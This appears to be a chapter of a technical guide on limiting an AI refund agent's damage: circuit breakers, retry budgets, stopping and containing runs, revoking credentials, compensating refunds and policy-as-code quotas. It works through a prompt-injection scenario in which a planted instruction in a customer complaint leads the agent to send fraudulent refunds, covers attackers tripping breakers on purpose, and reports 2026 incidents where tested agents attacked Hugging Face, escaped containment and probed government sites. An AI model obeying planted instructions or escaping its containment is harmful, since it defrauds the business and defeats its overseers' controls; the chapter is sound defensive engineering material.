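Other tasks have no milestone that software can check. Suppose the shop asks an agent why returns rose in the spring. The agent might search orders, reviews and courier reports without repeating a call, and the shop's software couldn't tell from its records whether the agent was getting closer to an answer. The host system could check that the agent had examined 500 orders, but that would only confirm that it had done some work. A person could read the agent's notes every 20 steps and decide whether to allow 20 more, which is practical for one important question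 but not for hundreds of routine ones. For most questions like this, the shop would do better to set a fixed budget, perhaps $2, and take whatever the agent has found when the money runs out.

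## Circuit breakers and how they trip and reset

A progress cap works on one run at a time. If the payment provider stops answering, each run that needs a refund can waste 20 steps before its own cap ends it. A circuit breaker can count failures across runs and block the failing call for all of them.

The name comes from electrical wiring, where a circuit breaker cuts the current when it is too high and can then be switched back on, unlike a fuse, which melts and has to be replaced. Software engineers usually credit the software version to Michael Nygard's book *Release It!*, but in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, AWS engineer Brooker (2022) isn't sure the idea began there. Netflix built the pattern into Hystrix, a library for services that call one another. By default, Hystrix blocks calls to a service when there have been more than 20 requests in ten seconds and more than half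 of them failed, according to Spring Cloud's *Circuit Breaker*.

### Closed, open and half-open

A circuit breaker, named after the electrical device, has three states. It lets calls through when closed and immediately refuses every call when open. After a waiting period, an open breaker becomes half-open and allows one trial call. It closes if that call succeeds and opens again if it fails.

```
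circuit breaker (trip at f failures in the last n calls, wait w)
before a call:
    if state is open and now - opened_at >= w:
        state = half-open, trial_running = no
    if state is open: refuse
    if state is half-open and trial_running: refuse
    if state is half-open: trial_running = yes, mark this call as the trial
    allow
after a call:
    if this call was the trial:
        if it succeeded: state = closed, clear the record
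        otherwise: state = open, opened_at = now
    otherwise, if state is closed:
        add the result to the record
        if the last n results include f failures:
            state = open, opened_at = now
```

The waiting period is usually short. A copy of the Hystrix source code on yawk.at sets it to five seconds, and *Napkin Problem 11*, an engineering tutorial, uses 15 seconds. The trial call needs a time limit, because a call that never returned would leave the breaker half-open forever. Tripping the breaker doesn't stop requests that the executor has already sent. If five refunds are in progress when the breaker opens, all five may still go through.

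The developer has to decide what happens when the breaker refuses a call. In the tutorial's example, a website that can't reach its login records treats visitors as logged out. The shop could tell customers that staff will handle their refund. But if the service behind the breaker is a safety check, such as fraud screening, the system should fail closed and refuse the refund.

### Failing tools and faulty planners

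In *Five principles of circuit breakers*, an article for the payment company Worldpay, Brodie (2020) explains that timeouts mainly protect the program making a call, while breakers mainly protect the service receiving it. In an agent, either the caller or the service may be at fault.

If the payment provider is overloaded, a breaker gives it time to recover and saves the agent from waiting for calls that will fail. If the planner is mistaken or manipulated, the breaker has to stop the planner from using the provider, which may be working perfectly. Counting errors helps only in the first case, so the two cases need different warning signals. They also need different rules for restoring service.

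Which tools a breaker should block depends on why it tripped. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into the tool calls of three kinds of agent. The one with a separate planning stage usually responded to a failure by replanning with a different tool, which helps during an outage. But if a shop blocks refunds because it suspects manipulation, the planner might issue store credit instead, so the breaker has to cover every tool that can pay a customer.

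### How retries multiply

Without a breaker, a failing service can receive far more calls than a healthy one. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter in its book on running large services, describes a web page, a frontend and a backend that each retry a failed request three times. Each layer makes four attempts, so one click can cause 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts on the database. If too much traffic caused the failure, the retries make it worse.

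An agent adds a fourth layer of retries when its planner responds to a failure by proposing the step again. Suppose the shop's executor, gateway and payment library each make four attempts, and the planner proposes the $38 refund for a broken mug four times. The payment provider can then receive 4⁴ = 256 requests. If every payment went through and only the confirmations got lost, the customer would receive $9,728.

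Google recommends considering whether each layer needs to retry, and not retrying permanent errors. It also suggests a retry budget, such as 60 retries a minute for each process. Software that enforces such a budget may not count the planner's repeats, because each one arrives as a new request. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), which presents a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, limits recovery separately. Its test configuration reserved 10% of the token budget for recovery and allowed at most three recovery attempts per run. If the shop also allowed three recovery attempts and kept retries in only one layer, the 256 requests would fall to 16. A breaker next to the payment provider that tripped after five failures would let only five requests through before it opened.

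Many of those retries would fail anyway. *ChromaFlow* (2026) notes that retrying helps with temporary faults but wastes the budget on problems like a missing file. Iannillo and colleagues classified failures reported in public MCP projects and found that 91.3% were permanent, meaning that they continued until someone fixed them. The true share is probably lower, since people seldom report a fault that disappears by itself.

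The unique reference on each refund prevents double payment only if every repeat carries the same reference, and the planner shouldn't be responsible for ensuring that. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a valid reference and an extra one, then tested which they used after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid reference in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the valid reference every time. The shop can avoid the problem by having the host system derive the reference from the complaint.

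### What should trip the breaker

Errors are the easiest signal to count, but agents often fail without raising one. If the order system returns a price of $380 for the $38 mug, the software still records the call as a success. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, studied 150 incidents in systems built from several AI components. In 51% of them, the system kept passing its health checks while producing wrong output. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

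The planner can't be relied on to report faults in tool calls. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials, most of them with one fault inserted into the tool calls. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked. In a separate test on two of the models, a prompt to check every result made no significant difference.

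Paul and Nandy therefore recommend that breakers monitor the quality of results as well as error codes. The shop could count an order lookup as a failure if the record belongs to a different customer or the price doesn't match the catalogue. These checks catch only mistakes that a developer anticipated.

Refused actions are a better signal of a faulty planner. If the gateway keeps blocking refunds to customers who never placed an order, the planner is probably mistaken or following planted instructions. But with the $100 ceiling, the gateway also refuses one in twenty refunds requested by honest customers, and an attacker who asks for $99 causes no refusals.

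Failed reconciliation means the ledger and the payment provider's records disagree. It can reveal that an executor paid $152 when the ledger shows $38, even if every call reported success. But the shop learns about the discrepancy only after the money has gone, and a pending refund can look like a missing one. Checking the provider's records before each retry can prevent some of these discrepancies. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested this approach and found substantially fewer duplicate actions, while task success remained high.

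A breaker that measures spending speed catches unjustified refunds that error counts miss because the payments succeed. The shop normally pays out about $100 every five minutes. The breaker could trip when a refund would take the five-minute total above $600, which would stop a runaway executor after six $100 refunds, in less than a second. A $600 quota would block the same payment but allow more refunds as earlier ones dropped out of the window, whereas the breaker stays open until its reset conditions are met. The breaker can also trip on a burst of legitimate refunds, such as when a van with 60 parcels is lost, and it can miss a patient attacker who stays below the threshold. The growth detector, which relies on sudden growth in the model's input, has similar weaknesses.

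An anomaly score estimates how unusual an agent's behaviour is, often by comparing it with past sessions. It can catch problems that no single rule describes, but when problems are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose one session in 1,000 is bad and the detector classifies 99% of both good and bad sessions correctly. With 300 sessions a day, it raises about three false alarms a day and catches one bad session every three or four days, so only about one alarm in eleven is real. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a study of when to restart coding agents, proposes judging monitors by the value of the decisions they support. By that standard, this detector might be good enough to send a session to staff for review but not to shut down refunds for everyone.

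### Choosing the threshold

Some calls fail on a normal day, so a breaker that tripped at the first error would open constantly. Suppose 5% of the shop's calls normally fail, and the breaker trips at five failures in 20 calls. If failures are independent, the chance of a false trip in one group of 20 calls is:

P(5 or more failures) = Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 20

This is about 0.26%. If a fault raises the failure rate to 50%, the same rule trips in 99.4% of groups, and the fifth failure arrives after ten calls on average.

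| Trip rule | False trips if 0.5% of calls fail | False trips if 5% fail | Trips if 50% fail | Average calls to reach the threshold at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures in 20 | 0.013% | 7.5% | 99.98% | 6 |
| 5 failures in 20 | Under 0.00001% | 0.26% | 99.4% | 10 |
| 8 failures in 20 | Practically none | 0.0003% | 86.8% | 16 |

The best rule for tripping a breaker depends on the normal failure rate, which varies widely between systems. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a survey by the monitoring company Datadog in which 5% of recorded model calls returned errors. In the experiments for *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), 35 of 7,524 calls to model providers failed, or about 0.5%. At that rate, a breaker could trip at three failures in a group of calls and almost never give a false alarm. At 5%, the same rule would trip the breaker in one of every 13 groups.

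These figures are for separate groups of 20 calls, but the breaker in the pseudocode checks the latest 20 after every call, so it can also trip on five failures that would have been split between two groups. The shop's agent makes about 1,200 calls a day, four for each refund. At that rate, the breaker would trip falsely roughly every two days, compared with every six or seven days if it checked separate groups.

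Retries break the assumption of independence. If the executor attempts a permanently failing request four times, one bad order adds four failures to the record, and a second bad order trips the breaker. The chance that at least two of 20 orders fail is about 26%, a hundred times the 0.26% calculated above, and in nearly all of those cases two of the bad orders are close enough together to trip the breaker. The planner's new attempts aren't independent either, because the failed ones remain in its context. The breaker should count each order once, after its retries have finished.

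The length of the window also matters. The shop's agent normally takes ten minutes to make 20 calls, so Hystrix's default rule, which needs more than 20 calls in ten seconds, wouldn't trip even if every call failed. A rule based on the last 20 calls would trip after about two and a half minutes of complete failure, or five minutes if half the calls failed.

### Measurements in agent systems

Few researchers have measured circuit breakers in agent systems. Paul and Nandy tested them on a system with six components, including a document search, a language model and a tool executor. They injected 23 kinds of fault and ran 100 trials of each, with and without the breaker. The breaker tripped after five failures within 30 seconds and stayed open for 30 seconds, returning a fallback response.

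The breaker cut the average number of components a fault spread to from 3.8 to 0.4, a reduction of 89%, and added less than two milliseconds to each call in normal operation. This is good evidence that a breaker can stop a fault from spreading through a system of this design. It is weaker evidence about the shop's losses, because a fault that reaches only one component can still trigger refunds. Paul and Nandy warn that the results come from one test system and shouldn't be treated as guarantees. They didn't compare the breaker with ordinary retries that wait longer after each failure, which many teams already use.

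Some results reported for "circuit breakers" are for other kinds of limit. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) uses the term for a limit of three rounds of tool calls per question in industrial agents. The average number of calls fell from 11 to 4, and the facts did not change in any of the 24 answers checked. This limit is a step cap, because it stops the agent after three rounds whether or not anything has gone wrong.

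An agent may not manage well without the tool that a tripped breaker blocks, and these tests don't capture that effect. In Kraishan's experiment, the fault most like a tripped breaker was a tool becoming unavailable. Runs with that fault ended in the same state as a normal run of the same task 39.9% of the time, while two normal runs matched 63.3% of the time. The other three faults had no clear effect on this measure.

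### How much to shut down

Brooker objects to breakers mainly because they can turn a partial failure into a complete one. He describes a database split into three parts by the first letter of each user's name. A rush of users whose names begin with A overloads the first part, while the other two keep working. A breaker for the whole database either trips, unnecessarily cutting off users of the two working parts, or stays closed and does nothing about the overload.

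The shop could have the same problem if its payment provider lost contact with one card network. Suppose that network handles a fifth of refunds, and 5% of the others fail as usual. The overall failure rate is then 24%, so a breaker covering all refunds trips in about half of the groups of 20 refunds. Each trip blocks the four-fifths of refunds on the other networks, which would probably have gone through.

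Using a separate breaker for each card network answers the objection in this case, because only the broken network's breaker trips. But each breaker then has less data. The affected network handles six refunds an hour, so its breaker needs about 50 minutes to record five failures. That is acceptable during an outage, when a failed refund does little harm, but much too slow to stop a planner that is giving money away. The split also has to match the way the service fails, and Brooker notes that clients often don't know enough about a service's internal design to predict this.

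In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022), Brooker simulated 100 clients calling one service, each with a breaker that blocked only retries and always allowed the first attempt. The breakers began tripping at about half the expected failure rate, because each one measured failures from only its own client's few calls. Spreading the same traffic over more clients made the early tripping worse. A token bucket, in which successful calls add tokens and retries use them, responded more gradually but allowed too many retries when there were many clients.

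Brooker notes that clients could share their counts, but this would make the system more complex. The shop already sends every call through a gateway, so it can keep the shared counts there and then set breakers at several levels.

| Scope | What a trip blocks | Suitable signals | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | One tool, for every session | Timeouts and server errors | Stops healthy parts of the service |
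| Session | Every call in one conversation | Repeated refusals | An attacker can start another session |
| Customer | All of one customer's sessions | Refusals across several sessions | Few calls to judge from |
| Agent | Everything one agent does | Spending speed, failed reconciliation | Honest customers wait for staff |
| Whole fleet | Every agent | Several agents tripping together | Stops the entire service |

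The fleet breaker is for faults that agents share, such as a bad model update. If each of five agents had to reach its own threshold of five failures, the shop could have 25 failures before all of them stopped. A fleet breaker that opened when two agents' breakers tripped within ten minutes could stop the other three agents sooner. It should trip only on signs of agent misbehaviour, because a payment outage would also trip several agents' breakers, and the tool breaker already handles outages.

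### How the breaker resets

A breaker can close again after a fixed time, after a successful trial call or when a person resets it. Closing after a fixed time is simple, but it sends all the waiting traffic back at once, even if the service is still broken. Trial calls avoid this. Netflix's Hystrix, according to a comment in its source code, allows a single attempt after each waiting period until one succeeds. With a 30-second wait, a broken payment provider receives at most 120 trial calls an hour. Google's advice to randomise the timing of retries is also useful for trial calls, because a hundred breakers sending them at the same moment could overload a recovering service.

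A trial refund is a real payment for the shop. If the confirmation gets lost, the trial may count as a failure even though the customer was paid. The gateway could instead check the status of an old refund with the provider, but the provider might return that status while its payments are still failing. The next genuine refund, sent with its unique reference, is a better trial.

A timed reset is unsafe if the breaker tripped because of suspected manipulation. Waiting can give an overloaded server time to recover, but a planted instruction is still in the conversation 30 seconds later. Suppose the spending breaker allows $600, waits 30 seconds and then clears its total. If the shop had no other limit, a manipulated planner with a fast executor could collect $600 about 118 times an hour, or roughly $70,000. The $2,000 hourly quota would still hold, but the breaker would add almost no protection.

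Trial calls don't solve this problem because they test whether the tool works, not whether the planner's request was legitimate. The trial might be one of the attacker's own refunds, which would succeed because the payment provider is working normally.

A person has to reset any breaker that trips on refused actions, failed reconciliation or the rate of spending. *From Craft to Constitution* (2025) describes an agent runtime with an instruction that pauses the work and saves the agent's state until someone responds. Before resuming, staff should find out what caused the trip and start a new session without any planted text. If the text is in an email that the agent will read again, they have to remove the email too. Opening a breaker doesn't revoke credentials or undo completed actions, so those are separate jobs.

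Manual resets make false trips more disruptive. If staff take 15 minutes to respond, seven or eight customers wait for refunds each time. The shop can tolerate this with one false trip every two days, but a company with a thousand such agents would have about 500 false trips a day. Staff would probably start resetting breakers without investigating, which is little better than resetting them on a timer. Such a company would need higher thresholds for manual breakers, or breakers that block only the suspicious session.

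### Attackers who trip breakers on purpose

Anyone who can cause failures can use a breaker to shut down a service. Suppose the shop's lookup breaker counts every failed lookup and covers all customers. An attacker could trip it by sending five complaints with invented order numbers, which would block lookups for everyone. After each reset, five more would trip it again. *(Breaking) Circuits on Ethereum*, a post about breakers in blockchain finance, discusses this kind of disruption, known as "griefing".

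The shop can make the attack harder by separating errors by cause. An "order not found" reply results from a bad request, so it should count only towards the breaker for that session or customer. Timeouts and server errors can count towards the shared breaker. The shop could also require the five failures to come from at least four customers, although an attacker with several accounts could still meet that condition.

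The spending breaker is harder to protect because an attacker can deliberately cause the burst of refunds that trips it. A limit of $200 per customer in any five minutes would stop one person from using up the $600. Several accounts used together could still trip the breaker, but the shop would then have good reason to stop and investigate. While the breaker is tripped, staff can approve urgent refunds by hand through a separate tool that the agent can't use.

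## Containing the damage after a stop

Suppose a complaint contains a planted instruction to refund ten other orders. The executor has just sent an honest customer a $38 refund for a broken mug. It then sends five fraudulent refunds of $100 each in half a second, and the next one trips the spending breaker. The payment provider hasn't yet confirmed the mug refund or the five fraudulent ones. A sub-agent is still looking up more orders, and several emails are waiting to go out. The breaker has limited the fraudulent refunds to $500, but the shop still has to deal with everything the agent has already started.

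### Calls in flight

The gateway must first refuse every new action from the agent, including lookups and emails. It should save the stop in the ledger, because a stop held only in memory is lost if the gateway restarts.

The six payments in progress are harder to handle. Each may have failed or gone through, or may still be waiting at the provider. Closing the connection doesn't cancel a request that the provider has accepted, and the executor would miss the reply. The executor should therefore send nothing new but keep listening for a minute or two.

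If no reply arrives, staff can ask the provider about each refund. But a reply of "no such refund" doesn't prove that the refund will never happen, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out. The provider's records may lag behind its payments, or an earlier request may still be in progress. If the provider guarantees to complete or reject every request within ten minutes and to update its records within two more, staff can rely on a reply given at least 12 minutes after the refund request. Without such a guarantee, a refund may stay unresolved, and the ledger should keep counting it as spent.

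If the $38 refund turns out to have failed, the shop still owes it to the customer. The safe way to resend it is with its original unique reference, called an idempotency key. The host system has to save this key before it first sends the request, or a crash could erase the only copy.

If a key expires after 24 hours and the agent stops on a Friday evening, a retry on Monday could pay the customer twice. Zhu and colleagues therefore don't accept an expired key as grounds for a retry. A key can also block a payment that the shop owes. If the host system derives the key from the complaint alone, the provider will treat a later postage refund for the same complaint as a repeat. Adding a refund number to the key prevents this.

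### Sub-agents and queued jobs

Ending the planner's program doesn't necessarily end the programs it has started, especially on other machines. For example, a sub-agent may keep looking up orders and then request refunds. Queued jobs can last even longer. A failed refund might be set to retry in ten minutes, after staff think the incident is over.

The shop should block the creation of new sub-agents and jobs before listing the existing ones. Otherwise, a sub-agent could start just after staff finish the list. Every sub-agent and job also needs to carry the ID of the original run so that the gateway can refuse anything from a stopped run, even a job that someone forgot to cancel.

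A lease adds protection in case a sub-agent loses contact. For example, if each sub-agent has to renew its permission with the host system every minute, the permission lapses within a minute once the host stops renewing it. The gateway has to enforce the expiry, because a faulty sub-agent might not check the time. If the sub-agent runs on another company's computers, the shop may be unable to end its program and can then only cut off its access.

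### Revoking credentials

Staff also need to revoke the executor's credentials in case a copy exists outside the gateway. Many services use signed access tokens, which are credentials with an expiry time. A service that receives a token can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the system that issued it. This is fast, but the service doesn't learn that the issuer has revoked the token, so a copy keeps working until it expires.

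If an attacker can use a copied token directly with the payment provider, the maximum loss depends on how long the token remains valid rather than how quickly staff react. At ten refunds a second and $100 each, a token with an hour left could cost the shop $3.6 million, and one with five minutes left $300,000. Short-lived tokens help, but even five minutes is far too long without another safeguard. The provider should also enforce its own quota, or check with the issuer before every payment that the token is still valid. Checking delays each payment, which hardly matters at 30 refunds an hour, but it also stops payments whenever the issuer is down.

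Revoking an access token achieves little if the agent can get another one. Many systems issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens, so staff have to revoke both. They should also end any browser session in which the agent is logged in.

Even immediate revocation may not stop the six refunds. Zhu and colleagues distinguish services that check a caller's authority when they accept a request from services that check it when the action takes effect. With the first kind, revoking a credential at 2:01 doesn't affect a refund that the provider accepted at 2:00. Revocation can also hinder the clean-up. If staff revoke the only key to the provider, they can't check what happened to the payments, so they need a separate read-only key.

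### Separate compartments

If all five of the shop's refund agents share one payment key, revoking it stops all five. Giving each agent its own key makes it possible to stop one without stopping the others. Separate keys are an example of the bulkhead pattern, named after the walls that keep a leak in one part of a ship's hull from flooding the rest. Nygard's *Release It!* describes this pattern too.

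The pattern also applies to connections. Suppose refunds and order lookups share ten connections, and the payment provider stops responding. Stuck refunds soon occupy all ten, so lookups stop too, even though the order system is working. Giving each task its own pool of five would keep lookups running. Separate pools waste some capacity, because a busy pool can't use the other's idle connections.

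Separating customers would protect better against the planted instruction. For each complaint, the gateway could issue a credential that only allows a refund of the order in question, up to its price. The agent then couldn't refund any of the ten other orders, however convincing the planted text was. The gateway has to get the order number from the customer's account, not the planner.

Compartments reduce the loss only while they stay separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 agents under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that containment designed for isolated agents failed for many of them at once. The shop should therefore keep its shared ceiling of $7,500 an hour even if each agent has its own key and quota.

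### Memory, messages and evidence

Before anyone cleans up, the host system should copy the conversation, memory, queue and logs to storage that the agent can't reach. Restarting a program often erases its working files, and staff need them to find out what caused the stop.

The planted instruction may have spread by then. Some agents save notes for later sessions, so a note such as "this customer's linked orders qualify for refunds" could restart the attack the next day. The planner may also have included the instruction in a summary or a message to the sub-agent. Deleting only the original complaint would leave these copies in place, so staff should quarantine all of them, keeping them for investigation but letting no agent read them.

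*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. Suppose the host system logs which emails and saved notes were in the planner's input before each refund. If staff later find a bad note, they can review only the refunds it might have influenced, perhaps 14, instead of all 300 issued that day.

Restoring an old backup can cause new losses. A backup made after the attack contains the bad note, while an earlier one may list completed refunds as unfinished, so the agent repeats them. *Always-On Agents* also warns that a restart can bring back authority that the agent has already used. If a manager approved one $300 refund and the agent paid it at noon, a backup from 11 a.m. would show the approval as unused. Restoring the agent's memory should therefore never roll back the ledger or the record of used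 approvals.

### Working at reduced capacity

Thirty customers an hour still need answers while the agent is stopped. One option is a read-only mode, in which the agent looks up orders and drafts replies, and staff issue the refunds and send the emails. Another is to let the agent propose refunds but require a person to approve each one. If a review takes two minutes, reviewing 30 refunds takes an hour, so one employee could barely keep up on a normal day.

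The reviewer should read the original complaint and order record, because a manipulated planner can write a persuasive summary. Even with read-only access, the planner could copy one customer's address into a draft for another customer, or into a web search that sends it outside the company. Until staff know the cause, they should limit the agent to the order under discussion and start a new session for each complaint.

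Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a reduced mode on a much larger scale. After the July incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more limited way of running code and assessed each workload before letting it resume. In August, some workloads had still not moved to safer environments, and OpenAI was giving priority to moving safety and alignment research. That priority matters because a complete stop can also delay the work needed to fix the problem.

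Stopping can also do harm in smaller systems. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a task that removes an old configuration and then activates its replacement. A stop between the two steps leaves neither configuration in place. In the shop, an agent might pay a refund but stop before marking the order as refunded, and an employee who sees the unmarked order could then pay the refund again. Ordinary host software can mark the order without the planner.

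Designers should therefore mark the points at which a task can safely stop, and write fixed rules for getting from any other point to the nearest safe one. They should also write rules for deadlines that fall during a stop. Suppose a shop's agent cancels unwanted orders before the courier arrives at 5 p.m. If the agent stops at 4:30, the courier will collect parcels that customers no longer want. The shop could have the warehouse hold those parcels until someone takes over.

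Help Net Security reports that OpenAI also aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The activity could therefore continue for about an hour before staff pause it. A refund agent acts too quickly for that delay, so its breaker should stop payments before staff investigate.

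### Undoing what can be undone

In planning research, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state, according to *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls. Few business actions meet that standard, so companies rely on compensating transactions, which offset an earlier action without erasing it. A saga, an idea *POLAR* credits to Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987, is a long task divided into steps, each with its own compensating transaction. If a step fails, the system usually runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order.

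| What the agent did | Possible compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Requested a refund that is still pending | Cancel it | A confusing notice to the customer |
| Paid a refund | Ask the customer to return the money | The loss, if the customer refuses |
| Issued store credit | Withdraw it | Any credit already spent |
| Sent an email | Send a correction | The original email |
| Leaked a customer's record | Warn the customer | Every copy of the record |

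An email or a leaked record can't be recalled, and people may not agree on the monetary value of the harm a leak does. The best protection is to put irreversible steps last and delay them. If the shop holds each email for 15 minutes, which is how long its staff take to react, and they are alerted immediately, they can cancel every email the faulty run has queued. This hold is a kind of staged release, because staff have time to notice a problem before the emails leave the company. It would also delay customers' confirmations slightly.

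Compensation also has to account for dependencies between actions. Suppose the agent wrongly issued $100 of store credit and the customer has ordered a lamp with it. The shop has to settle the lamp order before it withdraws the credit. Zhu and colleagues prevent a step from being compensated while a later step that depends on it is in place or pending.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) automates this process. Its software logs every tool call and pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as a flight booking with a cancellation. The pairs come from the tools' descriptions or the developer, and the software uses a language model only if neither supplies them. When a task fails and neither a retry nor an alternative tool works, the software undoes the logged actions, starting with those that depend on others. On two sets of test tasks with added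 disruptions, it was 1.5 to 8 times better on time and token use than recovery methods that rely on a language model. Those tests covered failed tasks, which are easier to recognise than refunds that go through but should not have been approved.

RAC has a serious weakness for a shop that sends emails. If it can't find a way to reverse a tool's action, it treats the tool as having no side effects. An email tool with no "unsend" would therefore count as harmless. The safer default is to treat a tool as irreversible until a developer says otherwise. Undos can also fail, and in RAC's published procedure the first failure ends the rollback with an error report, leaving someone to deal with the remaining actions.

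*SagaLLM* (2025), an earlier system for plans shared among agents, saves each action's inputs, outputs and context so that compensation can work even when the original agent is unavailable, as it is after a stop. But according to Perera and colleagues, SagaLLM uses a language model to find the compensating action and its inputs, and the model could invent either. A model that has just picked the wrong orders to refund is a poor choice for deciding which refunds to reverse.

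It is also unclear who may undo an action once the executor has lost its credentials. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action should include permission to compensate for it if the original condition stops being true. In Agent libOS, by contrast, Zhang treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation. The first approach is faster and reasonable for cancelling a pending refund. The second is better for charging a customer's card to recover a refund, because permission to issue the refund doesn't imply permission to take the money back. There is little research to help choose between them. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of 435 works had any way to roll back actions, and none tested undoing a tool's effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

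Undo actions need quotas too. If a clean-up script selected the whole day's refunds by mistake, it could try to take $12,000 back from 300 customers, most of whom had received the right amount. Staff should first run the script on a list they have checked.

Zhu and colleagues tested how well language models choose among waiting, checking, retrying, compensating and asking for help. Two models each worked through interrupted tasks with a checker that blocked unsafe actions. They reached a confirmed safe completion in 9 of 58 trials when given only the evidence, and in 30 when a planning program also recommended each next step. In a separate test without language models, the planning program completed 28 of 37 cases, and so did three simpler methods. Ordinary code may therefore be enough to manage recovery, although the program was given every possible course of each fault in advance, which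 a shop wouldn't have.

### Deciding on a restart

Staff have to decide when to restart the refund agent, because neither a timer nor a half-open trial call can detect manipulation. Before restarting it, they should find the cause, quarantine every copy of the planted text, and check the ledger against the provider's records. If they can't find the cause, they can restart the agent in a reduced mode but have no good reason to restore full speed.

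In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its latest models after a research model gained limited internet access. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. This condition depended on human judgement and had no measurable threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell when OpenAI had met it.

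OpenAI resumed training on October 1 and disclosed this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, fixed the weaknesses they found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

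Those tests are better grounds for restarting than confidence alone, but OpenAI chose them and judged the results itself. In a separate review earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. An organization can avoid some of these problems by writing down its restart conditions in advance and having someone outside the agent's team confirm that it meets them.

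The restart can then happen in stages. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a staged restart in August, after a separate pause linked to the July incident and to early evidence of dangerous hacking ability in a coming model. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The shop might restart one of its five agents with approval required for every refund, then allow automatic refunds up to $20, and restore the $100 ceiling last.

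The same method limits damage from a new prompt or model. If all five agents receive a faulty update together, they can pay out $7,500 in an hour under the shared ceiling, but if one agent receives it first, its own quota limits the loss to $2,000. Staged release catches common faults much more reliably than rare ones. A fault that affects one refund in 1,000 has a 26% chance of appearing in the first agent's 300 refunds on its first day, and the shop would have to wait about ten days for a 95% chance of seeing it.

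## Writing the limits as policy instead of scattered code

The shop now has a $100 ceiling on each refund, hourly and daily quotas, a ceiling that its five agents share, a spending breaker and a progress cap. If developers write each limit into whatever code is nearest, a manager who wants to know how much the agents can spend has to ask someone to search the code. Policy as code puts the rules in versioned, machine-readable files separate from the application, and a policy engine applies them to each proposed action.

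### One quota in two forms

Inside the executor, the refund limits might look like this:

```python
def issue_refund(order, amount_cents):
    if amount_cents <= 0 or amount_cents > 10_000:
        raise Refused("amount not allowed")
    if ledger.last_60_minutes() + amount_cents > 200_000:
        raise Refused("hourly quota reached")
    provider.refund(order, amount_cents)
```

Here are the same limits in Rego, the language of an open-source policy engine called Open Policy Agent:

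```rego
package shop.refunds
import rego.v1

default verdict := {"decision": "deny", "reason": "no_rule_allows_this"}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
    input.tool.name == "issue_refund"
    amount := input.policy_target.value.amount_cents
    amount > 0
    amount <= 10000
    input.snapshot.ledger.last_60m_cents + amount <= 200000
}
```

The engine allows a refund only if every line inside the braces is true. Otherwise it returns the default, a refusal. Without the check for a positive amount, a refund of −$500 would pass the ceiling check and lower the running total, leaving room for more real refunds.

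| | If-statement in the executor | Rule in a policy file |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read it | Developers who know where to look | Anyone who learns the notation |
| Who can change it | A developer, by releasing a new executor | The limit's owner, after a review |
| Who can reuse it | Programs that call the same function | Any agent whose host sends the same fields |
| Who can test it | A developer with a fake ledger and payment provider | Anyone with sample inputs and the engine |

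A finance manager may find Rego no clearer than Python, so it helps to keep the numbers in a short, separate list that the rule refers to.

In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng (2026) made five changes to a team's spending limit, such as extending its window from 24 hours to seven days. With the limit in a policy file, the changes took 18 lines of policy and 4 lines of the code that moves the money. With the limit written into that code, all 22 lines of changes were in the code. The total was the same, but the policy file kept most of the editing out of code where a mistake could break payments.

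Moving a rule into a file doesn't correct it either. *NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written company policies into checks on tool calls, warns that an enforcement layer without judgement will carry out a policy's defects exactly as written. In a harmless example from Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, a sample rule returns a message that external recipients are blocked, but its condition matches only addresses ending in "@example.net". An email to any other outside company would go through, and a reviewer who read only the message would miss the error.

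### What a policy has to specify

Two developers could build different limits from the rule "Agents may refund $2,000 an hour." If there are five agents, one developer might let each refund $2,000 an hour, while the other might cap their combined refunds at $2,000 an hour. A usable policy specifies nine things.

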